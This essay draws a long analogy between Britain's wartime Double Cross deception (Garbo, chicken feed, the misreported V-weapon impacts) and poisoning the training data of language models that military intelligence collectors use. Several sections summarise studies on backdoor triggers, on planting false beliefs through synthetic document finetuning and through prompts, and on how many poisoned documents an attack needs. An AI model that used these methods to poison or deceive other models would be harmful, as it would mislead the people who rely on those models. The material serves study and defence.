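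There was also evidence that Germany had agents in Britain unknown to MI5. Hittite, recruited by the German consul in New Orleans, had instructions to order late breakfasts at a London hotel until a German contact approached him. MI5 knew of no such contact. For much of the war B1a therefore wrote its messages as though undiscovered spies might check them, and the Twenty Committee approved fewer false statements than it could have. Masterman later admitted that they had been too cautious and had wasted opportunities for deception. Only a gradual study of secret sources confirmed that the feared spies did not exist. Masterman acknowledged, however, that a source called Ostro and some others competed successfully with the British agents.

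Andrew counts 120 German agents whom MI5 turned during the war, but far fewer can have been important at any one time. Masterman thought that an officer should never handle more than two major cases at once, so five officers could manage about ten. Many of the other agents did not last long. B1a used Gander, who could transmit but not receive orders, for a few weeks. But the count also leaves out invented agents, such as the 28 sub-agents Garbo convinced the Germans he had.

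### How much of a model's data a deceiver needs

MI5 wanted to control every German spy in Britain because a single one still working for Germany could have contradicted the others. Someone poisoning a model's training data may need to control much less of it, depending on what they want the model to learn.

The best-known evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into training text of up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, intended to make the model produce gibberish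 after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The larger models did not need more documents, although those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

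When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful requests containing a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened with further training on clean text. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they warned that more complicated behaviour might take more data.

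A deceiver would also have to send more than 250 documents, because a collector discards much of what it gathers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a document altered through a web comment has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set, so getting 250 through would mean altering about 190,000 pages. An army whose radio nets the enemy is recording should get a much larger share of its messages through, but it cannot know how large.

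Some simple mathematics shows why the rest of the data hardly matters to a trigger but would matter to a claim about an army. Suppose that n_f training messages give a false answer to some question and n_t give the true one. If the model assigns probability p to the false answer, the loss from these messages is

L = −[n_f · log p + n_t · log(1 − p)]

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which means n_f/p = n_t/(1 − p), and therefore

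p = n_f / (n_f + n_t)

The formula does not include messages on other subjects. A collection of a million messages might contain 250 staged to suggest that a division is near Dover.

| Staged messages about the division | Honest messages about the division | Staged share of the whole collection | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0.025% | 1 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.025% | 0.5 |
| 250 | 4,750 | 0.025% | 0.05 |

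A secret trigger belongs in the first row because no ordinary document contains it, so none contradicts it. The model only has to see the trigger often enough to learn it, and 100 documents were not enough. A real division sends its own supply requests and reports, and each honest message the collector picks up moves the deceiver down the table. This is a simplification, since a real model also generalises from other examples and may start with some knowledge of the subject.

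An experiment on false facts fits this picture fairly well. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on statements about things the models already knew, such as the capital of France. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the statements were false, 27–33% when half were false, and over 55% when nine tenths or more were false. (The abstract also gives over 55% for the half-false case, but the detailed results do not support that.) The rates are lower than the formula predicts, partly because about a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither the true answer nor the false one.

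The experiment closest to a military one seems at first to show that a poisoner needs a very large share of the data. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, used 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small coloured patch to some of the training pictures and relabelled them "military truck". They then trained two image-recognition models and tested whether the patch made them mistake other vehicles for trucks.

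| Share of training pictures poisoned | Attacks that succeeded | Score on clean pictures (about 94–95 without poisoning) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (one model only) | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| 30% | 17–39% | 77–86 |
| 40% | 35–52% | 62–77 |

A collector would probably notice the damage in the last row. Liezenga and colleagues also doubted that the patch caused the errors, because the models often mistook clean pictures for trucks as frequently as patched ones. The simplest explanation is that the models had learned from hundreds of false labels that tanks and cars could be trucks. The researchers built a detector that was good at telling patched pictures from clean ones, but they cautioned that their collection of pictures was small and unlike what a military drone would see.

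These results are consistent with the 250-document finding. A fifth of 1,456 pictures is fewer than 300, so the two experiments used similar numbers of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed, so they could separate the effect of the number from that of the share. The vehicle study used one small collection throughout, so the number and share of poisoned pictures rose together, and it cannot show which mattered. It also does not show that an attacker would have to poison 200,000 pictures in a collection of a million.

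Neither experiment planted a false belief about an army. The model that writes gibberish after a secret phrase has only learned a reaction. The vehicle researchers taught a model to misread a picture, and they did it by changing the labels themselves, which a deceiver on a radio net normally can't do. Paris will still be the capital of France when someone uses the model, but a division may have left Dover, so a collector is more likely to use a model to interpret new messages than to remember old positions.

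A model that has learned a false fact may not act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. A simple program then picked the capital from eight cities by asking each model seven yes-or-no questions. It chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. The program could correct one wrong answer out of seven, but the gap between the models' direct answers and the program's choices remained without this correction.

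One experiment in the same study came closer to planting a story. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, but police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on 100 passages from such posts, which made up about 1.8% of the training text. The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training, although most of the questions had not mentioned arson. The same number of passages might not have this effect if they made up a smaller share of the training text.

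For an army, the share that matters is probably how much of the collector's information on one subject comes from the deceiver. For a real division, that could mean staging most of the traffic about it, and MI5's wish to control every spy would make sense again. An invented division is more promising because it has no real headquarters whose honest messages would contradict the staged ones, though photographs or prisoners could still do so. In either case, the deceiver knows how many staged messages he has sent but not how many honest ones the collector has, so he could easily be as wrong about his own control as the British were in 1941.

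## Making false reports believable: true reports first, then a story the enemy expects

MI5 controlled the German spies in Britain and could decide what they reported, but the Germans might still not believe them. An officer in Madrid or Berlin might distrust the agent, or trust him and still find his story absurd. The British let their agents send true reports to earn the Germans' trust, and made the false stories plausible by choosing ones close to what the Germans already thought.

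### Paying in true reports

Masterman compared running double agents to buying shares in gold mines with a shady history. An investor who wants a fortune has to hold on past the first small profit and may lose everything. A new agent was a liability for months, and often for years. MI5 had to keep supplying him with facts, because in Masterman's experience the Germans would usually accept a lie only from someone who had long told them the truth. Intelligence officers call much of this material chicken feed, meaning true information of little value that makes a source credible.

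Every week the Twenty Committee weighed what each release would give away against what the agent might achieve later. Suppose the Germans ask an agent about a certain aircraft. He has some training in aeronautics and lives where he could find out, so ignoring the question would destroy his credibility. But a full answer might do more harm than his later work could make up for. Masterman thought people who knew the agent and people who knew the aircraft had to settle such an answer together. The committee usually had to give up little, and many agents won German trust without revealing anything especially secret.

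An agent could steer his German employers towards questions the British were willing to answer. If they pressed him about troops in East Anglia, he could mention rumours of large movements in Scotland and offer to go and look, and they seldom refused. Case officers also planned far ahead, since an agent who was to report from Aberdeen in August needed a job that moved him there in April.

An agent did not have to be important, because German staff officers wanted facts from which they could draw their own conclusions. They learned more from a seaman who had seen a convoy, or a man who knew that a division had received arctic equipment, than from someone repeating a Cabinet minister's indiscretion. This suited the British, who could supply the equipment and let the Germans infer that Norway was the target.

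Other departments were always tempted to use up an agent too early. Masterman expected any naval officer to want an agent used at once if it might save a ship. In one case the authorities gave up the double-agent side of an operation so they could collect intelligence through it immediately. They got good intelligence for a very short time, but lost an agent who could have helped to hide the Normandy landings.

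It is less obvious why true reports should have convinced anyone. Suppose a German officer wonders whether his agent is genuine or under British control. A correct report should change his opinion according to

odds after = odds before × (chance that a genuine agent would send this) / (chance that a controlled agent would send it)

If a genuine agent would certainly report a fact this valuable, and the British would release it only one time in ten, the report turns even odds that the agent is genuine into ten to one. If the British would release it every time, even a hundred such reports leave the odds unchanged. Chicken feed therefore shows that an agent can find things out, but only facts the British would have hated to lose could show which side he is on.

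The Germans rarely seem to have reasoned this way. The British once ran an agent so badly, on purpose, that the Germans were bound to notice he was under control. They hoped to give a false idea of their methods, so that their other agents would look genuine by comparison, but the Germans went on trusting him. Several agents also warned of an invasion of Norway that never came. The British expected each warning to discredit the agent who sent it, but the Germans kept trusting them too. Rather than conclude that an agent had been lying for years, a German officer could more easily believe that the Allies had changed their plans, that the agent had exaggerated, or that the landing craft he honestly reported were dummies.

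### Garbo and his invented network

The most successful of these agents built his reputation entirely on false reports. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares 2001), a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, describes how Juan Pujol, a Catalan who detested both Nazism and communism, went to the Germans in Madrid and offered to spy for them. He apparently hoped to work for the British. The Germans accepted him on condition that he got to England, but he had no way to get there. He went to Lisbon instead and wrote his reports as though he were in England, using a map, a guidebook, a Portuguese book about the Royal Navy and an Anglo-French book of military terms.

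Before he worked for MI5, Garbo sent the Germans 39 invented reports in nine months. One described a convoy sailing from Liverpool to Malta, and decrypted German signals showed the U-boat command preparing to attack it. The British had repeatedly turned him away, but his wife finally reached them through an American attaché. Once they realised that he had invented the convoy, MI5 took him on.

Pujol's time in Lisbon does not fit Masterman's rule about truth well. The Germans trusted him because his reports were detailed and sounded right, and because they had no good way of checking them. True reports matter most when the reader can check them against other evidence. By 1944 the Germans would have prisoners and captured equipment from France, so Garbo needed a record that would hold up against them.

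In London, Garbo's network grew to 27 sub-agents by Tavares's count, one fewer than Andrew gives, all of them fictitious. They let him report on places he could not visit. Before the Normandy landings, five of them were supposedly watching troops in Scotland and Northern Ireland. They also protected his reputation. He got the credit for their good reports, and if the Germans caught a false one, he could blame the sub-agent who had sent it and get rid of him. MI5 could also invent a fatal illness or an arrest for any sub-agent who became inconvenient.

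Masterman came to believe that notional (invented) agents were generally best for deception, though for most other purposes he preferred agents who stayed close to the truth. Notional agents took at least as much work. The files on Garbo and his affairs ran to more than fifty volumes, even more than Snow's. The Germans thought so highly of Garbo that Hitler approved an Iron Cross for him, which civilians very rarely received.

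### A warning that came too late

The landings of 6 June 1944 put this reputation at risk. An agent with informants all over Britain could hardly miss the departure of the invasion fleet, and the Germans would want to know why he had not reported it. The Twenty Committee persuaded the Supreme Commander, General Eisenhower, to let Garbo send the Germans a true warning a few hours before the first troops landed. The warning had to arrive early enough to maintain the Germans' trust in him but too late for their divisions to move.

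Garbo told Madrid that he had sent a sub-agent in Glasgow to look into a rumour and expected to hear from him at three in the morning. He asked the Madrid station to stand by for an urgent message. The planners had allowed for the time Madrid would need to decode the message, encipher it again and send it to Berlin, but the Germans took longer. Madrid did not forward the warning until 6.08, when the naval bombardment had already begun.

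The officer in the formula above should have asked how much the warning harmed the British, because at the hour it was sent it did them almost no harm. Judged by its content alone, it was excellent evidence that Garbo was genuine, since the British seemed very unlikely to let a controlled agent send news of an invasion. Two days later Garbo began to report which units had landed, choosing those that German troops in Normandy had already identified.

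### The message of 9 June

The most important report followed almost at once. Historians usually date it to 9 June, though Tavares says Garbo sent it just before midnight on the 8th. Garbo claimed to have called in his agents and compared what they had seen. He reported that strong forces were still waiting in the south-east and east of England, and concluded that Normandy was a diversion to draw off German reserves. The next attack, he said, would probably come in the Pas de Calais, the part of France nearest to England. The waiting forces belonged mainly to a fictitious army group.

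Investigators later traced the message through captured German documents. It went from Madrid to Berlin, and by ten in the evening on 9 June General Alfred Jodl, chief of operations at the armed forces high command, had passed a copy to Hitler. By half past seven the next morning Hitler had cancelled movement orders to Normandy and stopped the 1st SS Panzer Division. Four armoured and motorised divisions reached the battle, but seven other divisions that could have gone there stayed to defend the Pas de Calais.

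Few deceptions can be traced so clearly to the person who made the decision, but the records show only that Hitler received Garbo's message, not that it changed his mind. Two other reports reached Berlin from Stockholm at about the same time. Karl Heinz Kraemer, a German agent whom MI5 did not control, came to the same conclusion from his Swedish military contacts, and August Finke predicted attacks on Norway and Denmark. Tavares credits the combination with a "galvanizing" effect but also writes that the message's impact was due wholly to the trust Garbo had won, and these claims cannot both be right. Hitler had also been reluctant to release reserves on 6 June, before any of these reports. Garbo's message probably strengthened an existing hesitation, and nobody can say how long it would have lasted without Garbo.

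The evidence that the Germans trusted him is much better than the evidence of what that trust achieved. They thanked him for his work in June and urged him to continue. After the war his former controller, who still did not know the truth, met him and said the Abwehr had thought him a superman.

### Calais and Magruder's principle

Garbo's conclusion was easy to believe because the Germans had expected a landing at Calais all along. Calais offered the shortest sea crossing, let Allied fighters spend the most time over the beaches and lay on the shortest road to Germany's industrial region, the Ruhr. The Allies only had to sustain the Germans' expectation after 6 June, when the enormous army in Normandy should have ended it.

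American deception manuals use the name Magruder's principle for the rule that it is generally easier to make an opponent keep a belief he already holds than to give him a new one. The name comes from John B. Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War. At Yorktown, Virginia, in 1862, he marched a small force back and forth in view of the Union army, whose commander, George McClellan, already tended to think he was outnumbered.

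Suppose a German officer has confidence r that an agent is honest and well informed. Such an agent reports Calais if and only if the main landing will come there. Suppose that any other agent reports Calais whatever the truth. A report of Calais then multiplies the officer's odds of a main landing there by 1/(1 − r), so his final odds depend on both what he already expected and how much he trusts the agent.

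| Chance the officer gave Calais beforehand | After a report from an agent with r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 90% | 96% |
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |

The numbers are hypothetical, but the pattern is general. The officer can be fairly sure of a story he already expected even if he only half trusts the agent, while a surprising story from a highly trusted agent leaves him about as likely to doubt it as to believe it. In this example, choosing a story he expects does more to convince him than years of careful reporting, and it doesn't require giving him any true facts.

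The principle does not help a deceiver whose enemy already expects the truth. It also makes success hard to measure, because an enemy who already believed the story might have acted on it anyway. Jodl said after the war that Hitler had always feared an invasion of Scandinavia and kept about 250,000 troops in Norway, some 150,000 of them purely as insurance. The Allies staged a threat to Norway in 1944, but they could not tell how many of those men would have stayed there without it. Soviet planners similarly relied that year on the German expectation of an attack in Ukraine.

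### Whether a model learns whom to trust

Plain training gives all sources equal weight, but a model may learn on its own which ones deserve attention. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, an openly available language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

Researchers took 4,000 famous people and gave most of them a random alias, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". The training text contained short definitions saying who an alias referred to, each beginning with one of two random strings that served as the names of two sources. The text also contained questions and answers about the people, such as what xyz did for a living. The answers always fitted the definitions for 1,000 people introduced by the first source, and never did for another 1,000 introduced by the second.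 By comparing definitions with answers, the model could discover that the first source was reliable and the second was not.

In the second stage the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers to show whether the sources were still behaving as before. The model then answered questions better about the people whom the reliable source had introduced, so the first stage had changed how much it learned from each source in the second. The difference was small but held over 20 runs with fresh random strings, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias.

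In one variation, which resembles the case of a double agent, the researchers had the reliable source give a wrong definition 5% of the time and the unreliable source give a right one 5% of the time. The model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false ones. The Germans treated their favourite agents much as the model treated the reliable source. When each source was right half the time, the model ignored the source and went by whether the definition fitted the answers.

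In one result, however, a third source that the model had not seen before did better than the reliable one when the researchers asked directly for names. They could not explain this, and it did not happen when they trained the model on all the data in a single stage. The effect also disappeared if a definition gave the name before the alias, and it was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. Above that size it grew, so the far larger models that a collector might use today could show more of it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues caution that they used only toy data.

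A later experiment found no advantage in merely looking reliable. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents that repeated a false fact. Some versions cited real, respected people and institutions, some cited fictional ones, and some cited none. The model accepted the false fact equally readily in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken its acceptance on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

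The two results are compatible because only Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model a way to check a source's statements. A model may learn to trust a source for its record without giving weight to its title, much as German staff officers preferred the seaman's facts to the minister's gossip. For a radio net, the record would be the sender's messages that later events confirmed, and the model could link them only if the training text still identified the sender, by call sign or by style.

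### Planting a fact that the model finds plausible

Slocum and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a planted fact behaves like something the model really knows. They were looking for a way to control models' beliefs for safety research, and they counted a model as believing a fact if it answered and acted as if the fact were true.

The researchers planted 24 false facts in a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, using a method they call synthetic document finetuning. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, then had another model turn the description into about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama on the result. They then asked the model about the fact and gave it tasks in which the fact mattered indirectly.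 For instance, a model trained to think that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven. They also told the models that their training had included something false, and had a second model argue with each one for four turns.

Success depended heavily on plausibility. The last column of the table describes a stricter test on a smaller model. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity, then checked whether it could pick out the planted facts.

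| Kind of false fact | Example | Under scrutiny | Did the classifier notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
| Earlier events, false but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
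| Blatant falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

Telling a model that it had learned something false reduced its belief only slightly, and letting it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made no consistent difference. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognised the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Models still accepted most of the plausible false facts when given the same test.

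The researchers also measured how likely the original model had considered each false answer before any planting. This predicted later success fairly well, explaining close to 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, were a weaker guide. These results fit Magruder's principle, though 24 facts are a small sample. For the recent events in the first row of the table, the researchers had chosen surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted the claim that it never happened. The original model already leaned towards the false version, so planting explains only part of the result, which is the same difficulty as with Hitler's troops in Norway.

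A claim about where a division will be next month belongs with the recent events. Nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts it, and it need not conflict with general knowledge. Military deceivers mostly want to plant claims of this kind, which suggests their lies would be among the easier ones to teach, much easier than the false capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment.

How the documents were written mattered too. Models given simple paraphrases of the same description repeated the false fact just as well when asked directly as models given many different kinds of documents, but they used it much less in other tasks. Documents also worked better when they agreed with each other and stated the fact plainly. Realism hardly mattered, even when the drafts contained obvious slips such as an unfilled "[Name Here]". A German officer would also have been suspicious of contradictions,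 but he would have noticed the unfilled name immediately.

Models usually came to believe the false facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though more documents continued to strengthen belief in the blatant ones. When the researchers kept the amount of training constant but repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, belief in one blatant falsehood fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in the plausible ones hardly fell.

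These conditions were favourable because the researchers chose the whole training set, half of it consisted of documents about a single false fact, and no honest reporter was sending corrections. Garbo, by contrast, wrote 39 reports in nine months from Lisbon. An army could produce thousands of staged messages, but they would make up only a small part of a collector's data.

A collector that looks messages up instead of training on them faces a different risk. When Slocum and colleagues put a false fact only in a model's prompt, the model used it but often abandoned it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to prevent this so that one model could play many roles in safety tests. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document followed a tag that stated the false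 fact it assumed. Then they put a new false fact in the tag.

A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. It usually went along with the fact but nearly always said where it came from. After training on 100 facts, the model succeeded 65% of the time, and after 10,000 it succeeded 86% of the time, although the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The trained model abandoned a fact more easily when challenged than a model trained on that particular fact. It also did worse on recent events, which it tended to attribute to the prompt.

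That last habit is useful to an intelligence officer because it shows him which message to doubt. A collector could accidentally damage it by fine-tuning a model on finished reports that restate intercepts as plain fact. The model may then learn to restate the next staged message it retrieves as fact too. Sutradhar and Roger did not test this.

### What true messages teach the model

Masterman's committee could roughly judge how much harm each true message would do, because each gave away something specific, such as the position of a factory. A collector's model learns from all the messages together, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the benefit to a model in an artificial setting. Their model answered held-out questions about people better after seeing correct definitions than after seeing none, and slightly worse after seeing false ones. So a source that tells the truth to gain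 credibility also improves the answers of the model it hopes to mislead.

Suppose a collector wants to know how often a request for bridging equipment precedes an attack. It has seen 25 such requests, and attacks followed 15 of them, or 60%. The deceiver now stages 20 requests without planning an attack.

| | Requests before the deception | Followed by attacks | Estimate after 20 staged requests |
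|---|---|---|---|
| No chicken feed | 25 | 15 | 15/45 = 33% |
| With 75 true messages first | 100 | 60 | 60/120 = 50% |

In the second row, the deceiver has first sent 75 more genuine requests, which attacks followed at the same rate, to build trust in the net. An analyst might now trust the net completely, but the model's estimate has become harder to move. It was also more precise before the deception, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points instead of 10. To do as much damage as he would have done without the extra true messages, the deceiver would need the model to count each staged request four times. The model might give the requests some of that extra weight if it learned which sources to trust, but the effect that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found was small.

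The deceiver can limit the harm done by true reports by telling the truth about one subject and lying about another. MI5 did something like this when its agents steered the Germans towards harmless questions. But even harmless material improves a language model, as dull conversations were meant to improve Unit 8200's model.

Garbo's warning of the Normandy landings was harmless because the troops were already at sea when it reached Berlin. A true warning that arrives too late to act on can still help an enemy who is training a model, because it shows what the days before an operation look like. One example would hardly matter, but an army that regularly let out accurate warnings a few hours late would give the enemy a labelled record of the army's preparations.

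The collector can also apply what the model has learned to every other unit whose traffic it intercepts, including units not involved in the deception. A committee that examined a thousand routine messages one at a time might find nothing secret in any of them and approve them all, without seeing what they revealed together.

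## False measurements: the reports of where V-weapons fell

A week after the Normandy landings, the Germans began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft. Its launch crew set the direction and distance beforehand but could not see where it came down, so they needed somebody in London to tell them. According to telescoper.blog's *Doodlebug Summer* (2014), Garbo's German handlers asked him for such reports in mid-June 1944, and Masterman writes that every active agent received similar questions. Zigzag, a British-controlled agent whom the Germans had trained as a saboteur, parachuted into Cambridgeshire at the end of June with orders to report on the damage.

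The British had some practice at misreporting bomb damage. When German bombers returned in force early in 1944, the agents reported roughly where the damage was, but understated its extent and left out enough detail to hide the pattern. In March the Home Defence Executive, which coordinated civil and military defence, judged that incendiary bombs were doing less harm than high explosive, and the agents then gave the Germans the opposite impression.

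The flying bombs posed a harder problem, which R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry, described in a memoir quoted in *Double cross*, a statistical article on the later rocket attacks. True reports would help the Germans correct their aim, but reconnaissance photographs might expose false ones and ruin the agents. An agent living in London also could not plausibly be wrong about a hit on a famous building. Masterman pointed out that if a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral, it was useless to report that it had hit a cinema in Islington. London's evening papers later made the problem worse by printing maps of which boroughs the bombs had hit.

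Most of the bombs were falling two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. The British planned to exaggerate the number that fell in the north and west of London and, where possible, to say nothing about those in the south and east. The Germans would then think they were firing too far and shorten the range.

### True places and misleading times

Jones thought of a way to do this without inventing any damage. A photograph shows where a bomb fell but not when, and he knew that real agents usually got places right and times wrong. An agent could report the true position of a bomb that had flown further than most, but give the time of one that had fallen short. If the Germans suspected that the second bomb had fallen short, the report would persuade them that it had reached north-west London. Anyone who noticed the wrong time would probably think it was an ordinary mistake.

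Masterman gives the Home Defence Executive all the credit for the policy, while Jones says he devised the method in the first days of the V-1 attack. Masterman also says the reported times mattered only against the V-2, the rocket that Germany began firing in September. He doubted that the Germans could tell which V-1 had landed at which time. Masterman wrote in 1945 and Jones published more than thirty years later, but their accounts are not hard to reconcile if Jones had the idea and the Executive won permission for it.

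The Germans could check little of what they heard. In *Re*, a newsgroup reply summarising Jones's memoir, Brader (1991) says that British defences kept German reconnaissance aircraft away from London from mid-1941 to mid-1944. When the Germans did get photographs, cloud covered part of the city, so they could not tell which damage was recent.

With the V-2, the Germans could calculate when each rocket should arrive, which made the reported times much more useful to a deceiver. Suppose one rocket hits Charing Cross at 10.00 and another lands six miles short at 10.40. The agent reports an explosion at Charing Cross at 10.40. The crater would appear in a photograph, and the time would match the launch crew's records. But the crew now believes that the second rocket's settings were right, when they actually send rockets six miles short. According to Masterman, the agents reported real incidents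 in central London but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short.

The British preferred minor agents for this work. Rover, for example, had no connection with the other agents, so the others need not be affected if the Germans caught him in a blatant lie. He was a Polish former boxer the Germans had trained as a radio operator. When they failed to answer his letters, MI5 sent him back to the Polish navy, and soon afterwards the Germans began to call him. A British operator who knew Rover's style answered in his place, then fell ill and died. A second operator copied the first one's imitation of Rover, and explained the silence and any change of rhythm by saying a lorry had knocked Rover down, breaking his ribs and dislocating his collarbone.

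### The argument over south London

The Chiefs of Staff approved the plan, reasoning that the bombs had to fall somewhere and it was best to keep them away from the most crowded areas. According to Evans and Delaney's *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, the inner boroughs north of the Thames had 10,373 people per square kilometre in 1944 and those south of it had 6,842, so a bomb that fell in the south would on average have about a third fewer people around it.

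Some civilian departments objected. According to Forces War Records, Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, was among those uneasy about the policy of pushing the bombardment south towards Croydon. The Cabinet rejected the plan because it would not accept "any direct degree of responsibility" for changing which areas the Germans aimed at. The Chiefs of Staff tried again, and in mid-August they obtained a grudging directive. It let the agents go on confirming the Germans' belief that they did not need to lengthen the range, and strengthen that belief within limits.

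The Cabinet's reason was weaker than it sounds, since true reports would also have changed where the bombs fell, by helping the Germans hit the centre. The ministers could have avoided any part in the aiming only by keeping the agents silent, and an agent in London who reported nothing about the bombs would soon have been worthless. Still, a minister could reasonably think it worse to send a bomb towards Croydon than to fail to keep one away from Westminster, especially as nobody could ask or even tell the people of Croydon. The directive partly met this objection, because it mainly allowed the agents to keep the German aim where it was.

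The approval also came late, only about two weeks before Allied armies overran the launch sites in northern France around the beginning of September and ended the main V-1 attack. The word "continue" in the directive suggests that the agents had already been misleading the Germans, but Masterman says the dispute hampered them.

### Whether the bombs moved

The best evidence that the Germans believed the agents comes from a captured map that Jones described. The Germans had fitted a small number of V-1s with radio transmitters, which MI5 did not know about, and took bearings on the signals to estimate where these bombs came down. The bearings showed the bombs falling short, but the agents reported that they were going too far. Somebody had written on the map that the agents were particularly reliable and that something must therefore be wrong with the radio method.

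It is much less certain that this belief changed where the bombs fell. Evans and Delaney mapped the 2,420 V-1s that hit London and found that their average position lay within 3.5 km of the middle of the County of London, with a bias to the south-south-east, the direction of the French launch sites. They concluded that deception had not significantly altered the pattern, and cited German missile officers who said that they never changed their aiming points during the offensive. But the British directive also aimed to keep the Germans from changing their aim. The map of impacts would look the same whether the officers left the range alone because the agents reassured them or would have done so anyway, so it can't show whether the deception worked. Similarly, German troops might have stayed in Norway without any Allied threat to it.

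The British claimed that their deception moved the average point where V-2s fell. Most of the rockets were launched from the Netherlands, so those that fell short landed further east. Masterman says that the average point moved east by about two miles a week between 20 January and 17 February 1945 and ended well outside London. The Security Service told Churchill that its agents were responsible. A scientific expert estimated the additional casualties if the average had been five miles further west, which the historian Christopher Andrew gives as 1,300 dead and 10,000 injured. But the expert knew nothing of the deception and thought the Germans had miscalculated. His estimate covers only the effect of a five-mile error and is no evidence of what caused it.

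*Double cross* tests whether the agents' reports affected where the rockets fell, using the recorded positions of 1,115 rockets. Because hits on distant places such as Norwich and Southend distort a simple average, it uses a method that police forces apply to serial crimes, which groups nearby events and estimates a common source for each group. The method assigned 679 rockets to a London group centred about 10 km east-north-east of Tower Bridge, the probable target. These rockets scattered around that centre with a standard deviation of 10 km, so only 39% fell within 10 km of it. According to the paper, the Germans almost certainly believed the agents, but this had little or no effect on where the rockets fell, largely because the rockets were so inaccurate.

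The rockets' inaccuracy alone cannot explain why a movement as large as Masterman's would not show up. The London group received about 47 rockets in an average fortnight, so their average position is uncertain by only about 1.5 km in each direction (10 km divided by the square root of 47). Masterman's two miles a week would add up to about 13 km in four weeks. But the researchers calculated no centre for a fortnight if none lay within 10 km of Tower Bridge, so they could have lost the fortnights in which the rockets had moved furthest. Their work gives good reason to distrust Masterman's figure, but it doesn't show that the agents achieved nothing.

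### Correcting an average

The German correction was simple enough to put into a formula. Suppose that the bombs miss by an average of e miles along the line of flight, with a minus sign for falling short. A share p of the reports is false and gives an average error of b. The Germans then estimate the error as

(1 − p)e + pb

and change the range by the same amount in the opposite direction. The true error after the correction is

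e − [(1 − p)e + pb] = p(e − b)

With no false reports, the next bombs land on target. The table assumes the bombs fall three miles short (e = −3) and the false reports show them going three miles too far (b = +3). The last two columns give the median, the middle value of the ordered reports, which the Germans could have used instead of the average. One column assumes that true and false reports each scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of one mile, and the other assumes six miles, about as much as the V-2 scattered.

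| Share of false reports | Average reported error | True error after correction by the average | Median, scatter of 1 mile | Median, scatter of 6 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 25% | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.6 | −1.6 |
| 45% | −0.3 | −2.7 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| 50% | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | +1.5 | −4.5 | +2.6 | +1.6 |

When half the reports are false, the Germans don't change the range. Above half, they shorten it, although the bombs are already falling short. If the bombs scatter little, using the median protects the Germans well until nearly half the reports are false, because a minority of extreme values hardly shifts the middle one. Once most reports are false, the median is worse than the average. If the bombs scatter widely, the false reports overlap with the true ones, and the median offers almost no protection, however many are false.

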